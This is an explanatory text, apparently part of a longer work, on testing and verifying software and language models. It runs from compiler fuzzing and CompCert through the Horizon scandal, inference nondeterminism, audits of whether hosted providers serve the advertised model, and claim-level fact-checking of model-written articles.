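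Nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, so the team compiled each program with several compilers, ran each version and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced that version was probably at fault. This works only if the program has a single correct meaning. The C standard leaves the effects of 191 kinds of operation undefined and allows a choice of results for another 52, so Csmith has to generate programs whose output doesn't depend on any of these.

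A majority of compilers could also be wrong, since independently written programs sometimes fail on the same input. But the team never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. A version of GCC shipped with the Ubuntu operating system mistranslated a five-line function comparing 1 with 255, so that it reported 1 as larger. The compilers' existing test suites had missed these bugs, including 25 that GCC's developers considered serious enough to hold up a release.

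Newer versions were not always more reliable. When the team compiled a million random programs with ten versions of LLVM, the rate of wrong results rose from about 0.17% in version 2.2 to 7.5% in version 2.4, then fell to 0.0002% in version 2.8. These figures measure how often the programs triggered a fault, not how many faults there were, so one frequently triggered bug could account for most of the increase.

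### A compiler with a proof

Formal verification replaces a sample of tests with a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every input. A computer usually checks the proof. The best-known example among compilers is CompCert, which translates a large part of the C language. It works in a series of steps, and its developers proved that each verified step preserves the program's behavior. Together, these proofs cover the path from a formal description of C to a formal description of the processor's instructions.

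Yang and colleagues still found faults in CompCert, and the wrong translations came from outside the proof:

- *Unproved code.* Six bugs were in the front end, the part that reads the C program, which the proof did not yet cover. One of them led to a program in which −1 was not less than or equal to 1.
- *An incomplete specification.* Two bugs arose because CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor left out the size limit on a number inside an instruction. The limit was 16 bits, enough for values down to −32,768, but CompCert produced −44,432. The next tool in the chain rejected these instructions.

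The team found no bugs in the middle of CompCert, the part that rearranges code to run faster, although they had found bugs in that part of every other compiler they tested. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end, the team spent about six years of processor time testing the development version and found no wrong translations. Testing with Csmith had revealed wrong translations in each of the commercial compilers within a few hours.

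This is strong evidence that the proof prevented real errors, but it limited optimization. Regehr, one of Csmith's authors, describes CompCert as only "lightly optimizing", meaning it does less than GCC or commercial compilers to make programs fast. A proof also can't show that the specification is what people wanted. A date function proven to match Excel's calendar exactly would still wrongly give 1900 a 29 February.

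### What Rice's theorem rules out

People can prove a particular compiler correct, but no tool can automatically check every program and always give the right answer. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under the theorem, no program can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none do.

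The leap-year function shows why. Suppose a tool could decide whether any given program is a correct leap-year function. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, ignores its output, and then applies the Gregorian rule to the year. If P stops, the new program is a correct leap-year function. If P runs forever, the new program never returns an answer, so it is not correct. Applying the tool to the new program would therefore determine whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case, so the tool cannot exist.

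Despite the theorem, people can still prove that a particular program is correct, as CompCert's developers did for most of their compiler. They can also build tools that sometimes return "don't know" or that handle only a restricted class of programs. For example, no general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike, but a method exists for programs with a fixed, finite number of internal states.

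A chatbot that reads and writes a limited number of tokens can receive only finitely many inputs. A tester could in principle try them all, so Rice's theorem is not what makes it hard to verify either. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible inputs of just 100 tokens, which is far too many to run, and most of them have no specification that defines a right answer.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

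Few people who rely on a program's output have seen its tests, let alone a proof. The UK Post Office kept its branch accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) acknowledges that courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, on this false evidence. Printing the accounts again would not have exposed the error, because the new copy would have come from the same faulty records.

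Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer document to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the contents. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this section, and Parliament did.

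A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty. The prosecution then has to prove that it was working. But as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, anyone without access to the system is unlikely to have evidence of a fault. A sub-postmaster could see the shortfall on the screen but not the code or the error logs.

Reform has been slow. A working group sent the ministry its proposals in November 2020, according to the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' post *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020). The ministry asked the public for evidence in January 2025. On 10 March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit seriously challenged computer evidence only if satisfied that it was reliable. Its proposer, Baroness Chakrabarti, withdrew it, according to the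 transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Another supporter, Lord Arbuthnot, had met the minister and believed she would deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. The presumption therefore remained in force after the debate.

Some other countries have stricter requirements. Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter in which the minister wrote that German courts rely on a system's output only if the system has met formal test protocols, and that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. He added that criminal courts in those countries had not "ground to a halt".

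The ministry's proposed reform would cover evidence generated by AI. But proof that the computer was operating correctly would not make a language model's answer any more likely to be true, because a model that invents a fact may be running exactly as its developers built it.

### Re-running published notebooks

Deterministic software can also fail to reproduce its own results. Many scientists publish their calculations as Jupyter notebooks, which combine code, its output and explanatory text. In principle, anyone can run the code again and get the same output. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) tried to do this automatically with notebooks written in Python.

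| Stage | Notebooks |
|---|---|
| Found in repositories linked to biomedical papers | 27,271 |
| Selected for an automatic rerun | 15,817 |
| Required software installed successfully | 10,388 |
| Ran to the end without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave the same results as the original | 879 |

Only 5.6% of the notebooks selected for a rerun gave the original results. Another 324 ran to the end but gave different results. In a first round two years earlier, with a smaller collection, 5.9% had given identical results.

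Most failures had nothing to do with the scientific calculation. In 6,588 cases the notebook stopped because Python could not find or load software that the code needed, and in 1,249 cases a data file was missing or could not be opened. Samuel and Mietchen made no repairs by hand, although many of these problems would have been easy to fix in a single notebook. The 5.6% therefore measures the share of notebooks that rerun without manual repair, not the share of papers that are correct.

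The 324 notebooks with different results are more worrying, because they gave no error message. Only one of them came with a standard file listing the software it needed, compared with at least 353 of the 879 that gave identical results. Without that file, the rerun used whatever versions came with a standard installation, which may have calculated something differently. Some notebooks may also have used random numbers, or data that had changed since publication.

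A deterministic program can still fail in this way, because its state includes the version of every piece of software it calls. A scientist who publishes the code without those versions has published only part of the system.

### What carries over to language models

Tests, oracles and regression runs all work on language models. For example, a developer could rerun a test on 200 physicists' birthplaces after every update. Suppose the old version gets 180 right and the new one gets 184. The new version may have corrected 14 wrong answers and introduced 10 new errors, so the developer has to compare the versions question by question. Because a model's answers vary, the developer also has to run each question several times and compare how often each version answers it correctly.

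Testers can also use metamorphic tests on language models. A tester who doesn't know where Feynman was born can ask a model for his birthplace in English and in French. If one answer is Queens and the other Manhattan, at least one is wrong. If both are Queens, the model passes, as the program that computes powers of 2 did, but both answers may still be false.

A language model can't be repaired in the way ordinary software can. The leap-year fault was in one line, and a programmer who reads version 3 can see that it follows the rule for every year. Repairs to ordinary software can also go wrong, as version 2 did, but the programmer can see exactly what changed and work out which inputs it affects. A language model has no faulty line to correct. Training it to answer "Manhattan" adjusts parameters that it also uses for other answers, and the developer can't work out which of those answers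 will change. A regression run can find some of the damage, but only for the questions it includes.

The software around a model is ordinary code and can be repaired like any other. If a search tool keeps retrieving an outdated drug guideline because of a mistake in its date filter, a programmer can find the faulty line, correct it and test the filter separately from the model.

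## Reproducing an answer and confirming which model gave it

Suppose a developer reruns 200 birthplace questions after an update and finds that 24 answers have changed. The update may have caused all of these changes, but a model's answers also vary between runs without an update. To separate the two causes, the developer needs to know how many answers change when the old version is rerun. If a company runs the model on its own servers, its customers also can't tell whether the advertised model produced an answer, because they receive only the text.

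### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

Horace He sent a model 1,000 requests about Feynman at temperature 0, and the answers still differed because rounding shifted the scores slightly between requests.

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines gives the example of a format that keeps three digits. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but that format stores it as 1250, losing the 3.4.

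The computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose the score for "Queens" is the sum of 1230 and four 4s, and the score for "New" is 1240.

| Order of addition | Steps | "Queens" | "New" | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large number first | 1230 + 4 = 1234, which rounds to 1230; each further 4 disappears in the same way | 1230 | 1240 | New |
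| Small numbers first | 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16; then 1230 + 16 = 1246, which rounds to 1250 | 1250 | 1240 | Queens |

Real models usually add with more digits than this, so the shifts are much smaller. But even a tiny shift can change which token is chosen when two tokens have nearly equal scores.

On a shared server, the order of addition depends on how busy the server is:

1. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together. The busier it is, the larger the batch.
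2. In a large batch, there is enough work for each of the chip's cores to add up a whole sum from start to finish. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then add their partial totals.
3. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, so the rounding and the final score change slightly.
4. If the two leading tokens are almost tied, the change can put the other one ahead. The software appends that token, and every later calculation starts from a different text.

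Thinking Machines repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, and got exactly the same result every time. This was evidence against many engineers' explanation that answers vary because the chip's cores finish in an unpredictable order. In another test, the team multiplied a single row of numbers on its own and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed, although mathematically the other rows have no effect on it. A server that received the same set of requests would therefore give the same answers again, but each user controls only one request in the set.

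### How far the answers drift

The 1,000 requests in He's test produced 80 distinct texts. Each was 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The 8 answers with "New York City" account for at most 8 of the 80 texts, so the 992 "Queens" answers must have later split into at least 72 versions.

Longer answers are more likely to differ between runs. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, about 1% of 100-token answers would be affected, compared with 63% of 10,000-token answers. Reasoning models are especially prone to this because they write out long working before they answer, and an early change in the working can lead to a different conclusion.

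*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, measured this by changing the number of GPUs, their type and the batch size. For one reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy varied by up to 9% and response length by up to 9,000 tokens, even though the software always chose the highest-scoring token. A published comparison in which one model beats another by two or three points could therefore be reversed on different hardware. The paper's remedy, LayerCast, stores the parameters in 16 bits to save memory but calculates in 32 bits, which makes rounding errors much smaller.

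Some models' answers vary far more than others' when a test is repeated. In a set of tests on financial tasks at temperature 0, two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave fully consistent answers, while GPT-OSS-120B, with about 120 billion, was consistent in only 12.5% of runs. With only 16 runs per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the large model is wide, from 3.5% to 36%. Consistency also depended on the task. Database queries stayed stable even at a temperature of 0.2, but answers based on retrieved documents varied.

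These results don't show that size itself causes drift, because only one model of that size was tested and the models ran on different services. GPT-OSS-120B can also be made repeatable, since the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, have successfully tested their deterministic mode on it.

### Making a server repeat its answers

A GPU runs its calculations in small programs called kernels. A kernel is batch-invariant if it adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. One way to ensure this is to split long sums into pieces of a fixed size. For example, the kernel can always split 1,000 numbers into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, rather than choosing the number of pieces based on how many cores are free.

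With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. These kernels are slower because the fixed order sometimes leaves cores idle. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, Thinking Machines generated 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds with the ordinary software. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the ordinary software.

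Anyone who runs an open model (one whose parameters are free to download) can now switch this on in vLLM. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation, the feature is in beta, works on certain chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, and may slow the server down. The documentation lists several dozen tested models. The feature also works at temperatures above 0 if the user fixes the seed, so a repeatable answer doesn't have to be the most likely one.

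In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues make answers repeatable without slowing down every request. When a request needs a repeatable answer, their server generates tokens with the usual fast kernels, then replays them in a fixed order of addition. It keeps the tokens that are sure to come out the same on every run and regenerates the rest. Other requests skip the replay, so a bank could use it for regulatory reports while ordinary chats on the same server run at full speed.

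Both methods fix the order of addition, but a different GPU or a new version of the software can still change the scores.

### What users of hosted models can and cannot fix

Users of a hosted model can't choose the kernels or the batch size. They can keep the following the same, where the service allows it:

- the exact wording of the request, including any earlier messages and attached documents;
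- a dated version of the model, instead of a general name that the provider may later point to a newer version;
- the temperature, the seed and the maximum length;
- the retrieved passages, by saving them and pasting them into the next request instead of searching again.

Even then, identical answers are not guaranteed, because the load on the server still varies.

In practice, a developer can instead measure the drift by sending each birthplace question 20 times before an update and 20 times afterwards. If the old version answered "Queens" 19 times and the new one 18 times, there is little sign of a change. If the count falls to 3, ordinary variation is very unlikely to explain the drop. The requests are best spread over several days, because 20 requests sent in the same minute may all meet the same server load.

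A provider can change a model's answers without changing its name, for example by updating its hidden instructions, its search tool or the software that runs it. After the provider retires a model, a researcher's saved answers are still evidence of what it wrote, but nobody can use the provider's service to test whether it usually wrote the same thing or how it would have answered a slightly different question.

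A researcher can rerun an open model years later by keeping a copy of its parameters and the exact software used to run it. Without that software, the model may no longer run, as has happened with many scientific notebooks.

### When a service does not run the model as advertised

Several companies may offer the same open model, and their versions can behave differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a check by Moonshot AI, which developed the model Kimi K2. Moonshot AI compared how and how often the model called outside tools when different companies ran it. Some companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version.

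A common reason for such differences is quantization, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits. A 4-bit copy needs about a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one and is cheaper to run, but its scores are less accurate. A company may advertise the 16-bit model but run the 4-bit copy, either to save money or by mistake.

Developers can also make mistakes with their own models. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a bug that had gone undetected for weeks. The parameters were correct, but the software that chose each token often excluded the most likely one. Some users who wrote in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors. Confirming which model gave an answer therefore means checking both its parameters and how the software chose each token.

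### Replaying a text with the same seed

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, replays a finished text on a trusted copy of the model. It relies on a common way of sampling. The software uses the seed to generate a random number g(i) for every token i in the vocabulary, and calculates

z(i) = s(i) + T × g(i)

where s(i) is the token's score and T is the temperature. It then picks the token with the highest z. If the random numbers come from a particular distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, each token's chance of being picked is exactly what the usual temperature formula gives.

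A verifier who knows the seed can generate the same random numbers. The only remaining difference should then be rounding, so the verifier and the provider should nearly always pick the same token. The Token-DiFR score measures how far apart they are at each position:

D = (highest z that the verifier finds) − (the verifier's z for the token that the provider returned)

Suppose that the correct scores are 12 for "Queens" and 10 for "New", the temperature is 1, and the seed gives random numbers of −0.5 and 1.4. The verifier calculates

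- "Queens": 12 − 0.5 = 11.5
- "New": 10 + 1.4 = 11.4

and expects "Queens". If the provider returned "Queens", D is 0. Now suppose the provider used a quantized copy that scored "Queens" at 11.8 instead of 12. Its z for "Queens" would be 11.3, so it would return "New", and D would be 11.5 − 11.4 = 0.1.

A single difference of 0.1 proves little, because rounding can occasionally cause one. The check therefore uses many tokens:

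1. The verifier runs known correct setups, perhaps on several kinds of GPU, to find out how large D normally gets.
2. The provider returns a text and the seed.
3. The verifier feeds the request and the whole text into the trusted copy. Because the text already exists, the model can process all its tokens in parallel, often three to five times as fast as generating them.
4. The verifier calculates D for every token, caps extreme values and takes the average.
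5. If the average is higher than correct setups produce, the verifier flags the provider.

Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens matched between provider and verifier in most correct setups, though for one model the share fell to 97% on an older type of GPU and to 95% with different software. A high match rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because most tokens are easy to predict. Even with 4-bit copies, 92% to 93% of tokens matched, and with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% matched. The size of the differences therefore matters as well as their number.

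The team measured detection with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen batch of text from a faulty setup scores higher than one from a correct setup. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the hardest of the three models tested, the AUC for detecting 4-bit quantization was 0.999 with 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words. A stricter version, which counts only thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of correct batches, gave 0.977. With 1,000 tokens, both values rounded to 1.

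Smaller faults are harder to find. For the same model, Token-DiFR couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens, when the setups counted as correct included different GPUs. A few thousand tokens were enough when the verifier's hardware and software matched the provider's.

The team also simulated a bug in which the software ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the leading candidates. For the hardest model, averaging over thousands of normal tokens hid some of these rare errors. A version of the score that kept only the largest differences detected them with 10,000 tokens. A provider that monitors its own service would therefore benefit from using several versions of the score at once.

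### An audit of five companies

In November 2025 the team tried the method on five companies that sold access to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They sent each company 2,000 prompts at temperature 0, where the seed has no effect, and compared about 500,000 tokens per company with their own copy of the model.

Groq's results were close to those of the 16-bit model it advertised, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the 16-bit reference. But Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template for turning a conversation into model input, with older hidden instructions, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score means that a service works differently from the reference, but its answers aren't necessarily worse.

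A dishonest company could also evade the audit by running the full model for requests at temperature 0, which auditors like to use, and a cheaper one for all other requests. To check ordinary requests, verifiers need the seed and the company's exact sampling method. They also need the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use Token-DiFR on closed models such as Claude or GPT, although their developers can.

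### Why matching hidden states is not enough

While processing a text, a model computes thousands of intermediate numbers for each token, called hidden states or activations. A provider can send a compressed fingerprint of these numbers along with the text, and a verifier with the same model can recompute them. Fingerprints can reveal a difference between the two computations even when both would have produced the same token. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, their version of this method detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens, with an AUC above 0.999.

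But matching fingerprints don't prove that the model wrote the text. Suppose an employee of the provider types "Feynman was born in Boston". The provider can feed this sentence into the correct model, record the hidden states and send them to the verifier. The verifier feeds in the same sentence and gets the same numbers. This shows only that the correct model processed the sentence at some point. Token-DiFR would probably catch the substitution, because "Boston" would have a very low z.

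Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider gains little from cheating in this way, since it still has to run the correct model to produce the fingerprints. But the saving may not be negligible, because a provider could generate the text with a small model and use the large one only to process the finished text, which is several times faster than generating it. The team recommends using both checks when the stakes are high.

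### Statistical tests without the seed

If a provider doesn't reveal the seed, a tester can still compare the overall pattern of its answers with the pattern from a trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- *Model equality testing* collects many answers from both and measures whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do. It needs only the texts.
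- *The rank-based uniformity test* takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the trusted copy, and ranks the service's answer among them by how likely the trusted model finds it. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly.
- *Cross-entropy* measures how surprising the service's tokens are to the trusted model on average. A quantized copy tends to produce slightly more surprising text.

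These tests can't require a particular token at a particular position, so a dishonest provider can evade them more easily. Karvonen and colleagues showed this by lowering the temperature of a quantized model until its text was, on average, exactly as surprising as the original's. The cross-entropy test then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the quantization. The rank-based test also did poorly at distinguishing 8-bit copies from the original.

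Their great advantage is that they require less from the provider, and model equality testing works even without access to any model's parameters. A customer of a closed service has no trusted copy to compare with, but can compare this month's answers with last month's. If a model answered "Queens" in 99% of 500 requests in October and in 70% of 500 in November, something in the service has almost certainly changed. The test can't identify what changed or which version was advertised.

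### What a cryptographic proof establishes

A cryptographic proof lets a customer check a computation without repeating it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's parameters. In practice nobody can find different parameters that fit the same code. Each proof then establishes a statement of the form

y = F(W, x, r)

where W stands for the committed parameters, x for the request, r for the seed, y for the answer, and F for the exact procedure that turns the first three into the fourth. A provider that secretly used a smaller model could not produce a valid proof, except with negligible probability.

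Early systems were slow. One of them, zkLLM, needed 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A prover can wait until the answer is finished and then cover all its tokens in a single pass, so a much-repeated estimate of 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for one answer is too high. That estimate multiplied both times by 2,000 tokens.

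*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a way for a provider to prove that an answer came from a particular model, and applies it to three open models with 30 to 33 billion parameters. The customer contributes a random number to the seed, so the provider can't keep trying seeds until it gets an answer it likes. The proof also covers the rule for when an answer ends, since otherwise a provider could cut an answer short and still prove that the model had written every remaining word. If the provider adds hidden instructions to the request, the proof won't match the request the customer sent, and the customer rejects it.

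Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, reduce the work of proving a computation by proving only part of it. They divide the computation into chunks, and the provider commits to the numbers that pass between them. A random draw made after this commitment decides which chunks the provider must prove. It must always prove the first and last chunks, which tie the computation to the request and the answer.

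| System | Model | Longest text | Part proved | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | all | 92.5 s | 19 s | 134.8 MiB |
| Lim and Yong | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 8 tokens | all 47 chunks | 1,256 s | 17.7 s | 26.0 MiB |
| Lim and Yong | Llama-2-70B | 8 tokens | 5 of 163 chunks | 1,259 s | 46.3 s | 4.3 MiB |

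The times are not directly comparable, because Solberg used a GPU, while Lim and Yong produced their proofs on ordinary processors. Solberg's system also handled a text of 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds.

A partial proof can easily miss a false chunk. In the Llama-2-70B run, three of the five chunks were drawn at random from 161. If exactly one of the 161 was false, the chance of catching it was 3 in 161, or 1.9%. A provider that cheated this way every time would have an even chance of escaping detection in 37 independent audits, and about a 5% chance in 160. The random draw must also come from outside the provider. If it depends only on the provider's own commitments, the provider can change a false value slightly, see which chunks are drawn, and repeat until the draw misses the false ones. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds with GPT-2, a small model.

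### The model that the proof covers

Both systems prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point results depend on the order of addition. This removes the differences between runs, but the whole-number version doesn't behave exactly like the usual model. Solberg found that the most likely next token differed between the whole-number and usual 16-bit versions of Qwen2.5-32B at 13.7% of the positions in a standard test text. The gap was smaller on whole tasks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the whole-number version got 81.8% right, compared with 83.2% for the 16-bit version.

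A provider who wants to prove its answers with Sable has to serve its customers the whole-number version of the model. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the finished text through the model once, and Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. That may be acceptable for an occasional audit but not for every chat message.

Sable is also unsuitable for closed models, because each proof reveals a little about the parameters. After about 19,000 proofs, a recipient could reconstruct all the parameters. Anthropic's FlashProve hides them and has worked with a 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 4. According to *Maverick* (2026), FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt, and checking the proof takes about 21 seconds. The paper's own method, also called Maverick, is a faster alternative in which the customer's computer checks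 the server's calculations as they arrive. For a Llama 4 model whose parameters take up about 400 GB, the customer needs to store only 3.3 GB.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove the computations that closed services actually run, which use ordinary floating point, while keeping the parameters and instructions hidden. The provider saves a record of its computation, and the proof checks randomly chosen parts of it, allowing for a set rounding error. By default, it is designed to catch a provider when at least half of the computation or half of the tokens are wrong, so a provider could replace 49% of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song considers this acceptable because the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, affect nearly the whole computation. Lowering the threshold to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times the computing resources.

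In 2026, a customer can get either an exact proof for a slightly different model or a looser proof for the usual one. Neither is routine yet. For open models, replaying a sample of answers with Token-DiFR takes far less computation than either proof.

### A proven answer can still be false

Suppose a provider runs Qwen2.5-32B with Sable, and the model answers that Feynman was born in Queens. The proof shows that the committed parameters, the request and the seed produce exactly that answer. If Feynman was born in Manhattan, the proof is still valid even though the answer is false, because F describes how the model calculates and contains no facts about Feynman's birth.

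The same applies when a model uses outside sources. Song explicitly excludes the truth of what an external tool returns, so a proof could cover every step after a search even if the search returned a web page with the wrong birthplace. The customer still has to look for evidence about Feynman to find out whether he was born in Queens.

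## Checking a factual answer claim by claim

A reader can check an answer that only names Feynman's birthplace by looking up that one claim, but an answer about his whole life contains dozens of claims, some of which may be true and others false. To check a longer answer, researchers split it into atomic claims, which each state a single fact, and look for evidence on each one.

### The procedure

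1. *Split the answer into atomic claims that make sense on their own.* "He was born in Queens in 1918" becomes "Richard Feynman was born in Queens" and "Richard Feynman was born in 1918".
2. *Retrieve evidence independently of the answer.* A checker who opens only the pages that the answer cites will miss any source that contradicts them. Even the search terms matter, because a search for "Feynman born in Queens" favours pages that mention Queens.
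3. *Label each claim.* It is supported if the evidence states or implies it, refuted if the evidence contradicts it, and otherwise the evidence is insufficient.
4. *Aggregate.* Count the labels and turn them into rates.

Language models usually split the answer into claims and label them. Each label describes how a claim relates to particular evidence, so the same claim can get all three labels when checked against different sources. The Caltech guide supports "Feynman was born in Queens", the Jewish Journal's article refutes it, and the Nobel facts page is not enough on its own to decide it.

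### From FActScore to current methods

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularized this procedure in *FActScore*. They asked models for biographies of 183 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so a single verdict per sentence would have been misleading. Human checkers found support for 58.3% of ChatGPT's claims, and the share fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version.

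SAFE, published in 2024, used Google Search instead of Wikipedia and rewrote unclear claims so that they made sense on their own. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, criticised it for extracting everything, including "3.2 is a number". Their method, VeriScore, skips opinions, advice and fiction, and keeps necessary details such as dates and places attached to a claim. When people checked 320 of its claims against search results, 55% were supported, 2.8% were contradicted and about 42% were inconclusive. Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported".

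VeriScore is still in use; *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for instance, runs it with GPT-5. Other recent methods change one of the steps, for example by storing a claim's details separately or by reading whole documents instead of search snippets.

### Four rates for one page

Suppose an answer contains N claims, of which s are supported, r are refuted and u have insufficient evidence. *LLMpedia*, a 2026 project by Muhammed Saeed and Simon Razniewski, uses four rates:

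- precision = s / (s + r)
- true rate = s / N
- false rate = r / N
- unverifiable rate = u / N

One page in the project covers the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supported 4 of the page's 10 claims, refuted none and had insufficient evidence on the other 6. Precision leaves out the claims with insufficient evidence, so it is 4 / (4 + 0) = 100%. The other rates are shares of all 10 claims, which makes the true rate 40%, the false rate 0% and the unverifiable rate 60%.

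Precision is so high because it excludes the six undecided claims. Min and colleagues calculate "factual precision" by dividing by all the claims, as the true rate does, so the same page could be reported as 100% or 40% precise.

The rates also depend on which evidence the checkers use. When they used other websites instead of Wikipedia, five of the six undecided claims became supported, according to the project's companion paper, also called *LLMpedia*. With both sets of evidence counted, the true rate rises from 40% to 90%.

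### An encyclopedia written from memory

Saeed and Razniewski had models from three families write about 1.3 million articles without searching for anything. Each of the main runs started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The model marked links to other subjects, software removed duplicates and words too general for an article, and the model then wrote articles on the remaining subjects. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and a DeepSeek and a Llama model wrote about 120,000 each.

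A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each audited article and labelled them. The software searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so the article could not influence the search results. The software checked some articles against Wikipedia and others against a selection of encyclopedias, government sites, journals and news agencies.

The public audit covers 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. For GPT-5-mini, 68.4% of claims were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% had insufficient evidence, but these headline percentages are based on at most 5,670 of the claims. The companion paper attributes them to "a uniform random sample" and calls the whole audit "stratified". According to the main paper, the researchers drew 1,000 articles at random, found that Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects, and calculated the percentages from those 567 articles, with at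 most ten claims from each. Much of the rest of the audit comes from separate samples at different distances from Vannevar Bush.

| GPT-5-mini articles | Evidence | Articles checked | Supported, % | Refuted, % | Insufficient, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 link from Vannevar Bush | Wikipedia | 10 | 94.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 links | Wikipedia | 184 | 84.6 | 1.1 | 14.4 |
| 3 links | Wikipedia | 168 | 80.3 | 0.6 | 19.1 |
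| 4 links | Wikipedia | 134 | 72.6 | 1.4 | 26.0 |
| 5 links | Wikipedia | 111 | 69.0 | 1.2 | 29.8 |
| 6 links | Wikipedia | 102 | 56.0 | 1.0 | 43.0 |
| Random sample | Wikipedia | 567 | 68.4 | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| Same random sample | Other websites | 779 | 56.5 | 0.7 | 42.8 |
| Random sample, only subjects missing from Wikipedia | Other websites | 311 | 57.6 | 0.6 | 41.8 |

If the claims about the 433 subjects missing from Wikipedia counted as unsupported, Wikipedia would support about 39% of the claims in the random sample.

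The supported share falls steadily with distance, while the refuted share never exceeds 2%. Saeed and Razniewski connect the fall to Wikipedia's weaker coverage of remote subjects. Missing articles can't be the direct cause, because the Wikipedia rows already exclude subjects without an article. Wikipedia's articles on remote subjects may be shorter, or the model may invent more about those subjects, but the labels aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

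The choice of subjects therefore greatly affects the result. On 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited subjects, 86.0% of the claims checked in GPT-5-mini's articles were supported, compared with 79.1% in Grokipedia's. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Grokipedia's articles averaged 7,376 words and GPT-5-mini's averaged 2,016, so ten claims cover a much smaller share of a Grokipedia article.

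### What an unverifiable claim shows

If the labels in the companion *LLMpedia* paper are right, between 1.1% and nearly 32% of the claims in its headline sample are false, depending on how many of the undecided claims are false. These figures don't establish the paper's conclusion that the model's dominant failure is "silence, not error".

The conference page is evidence for the more favourable reading, since other websites supported five of its six undecided claims. Min and colleagues found cases that count against that reading. PerplexityAI, a search tool built on a language model, listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the actress Julia Faye's notable films. Wikipedia's page on Faye didn't mention the film and its page on the film didn't mention Faye, so the researchers counted the claim as an error. Of 30 unsupported claims they examined, 7 were errors that could be identified only by reading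 a whole page, often because the page lacked a fact it would be expected to mention if the claim were true.

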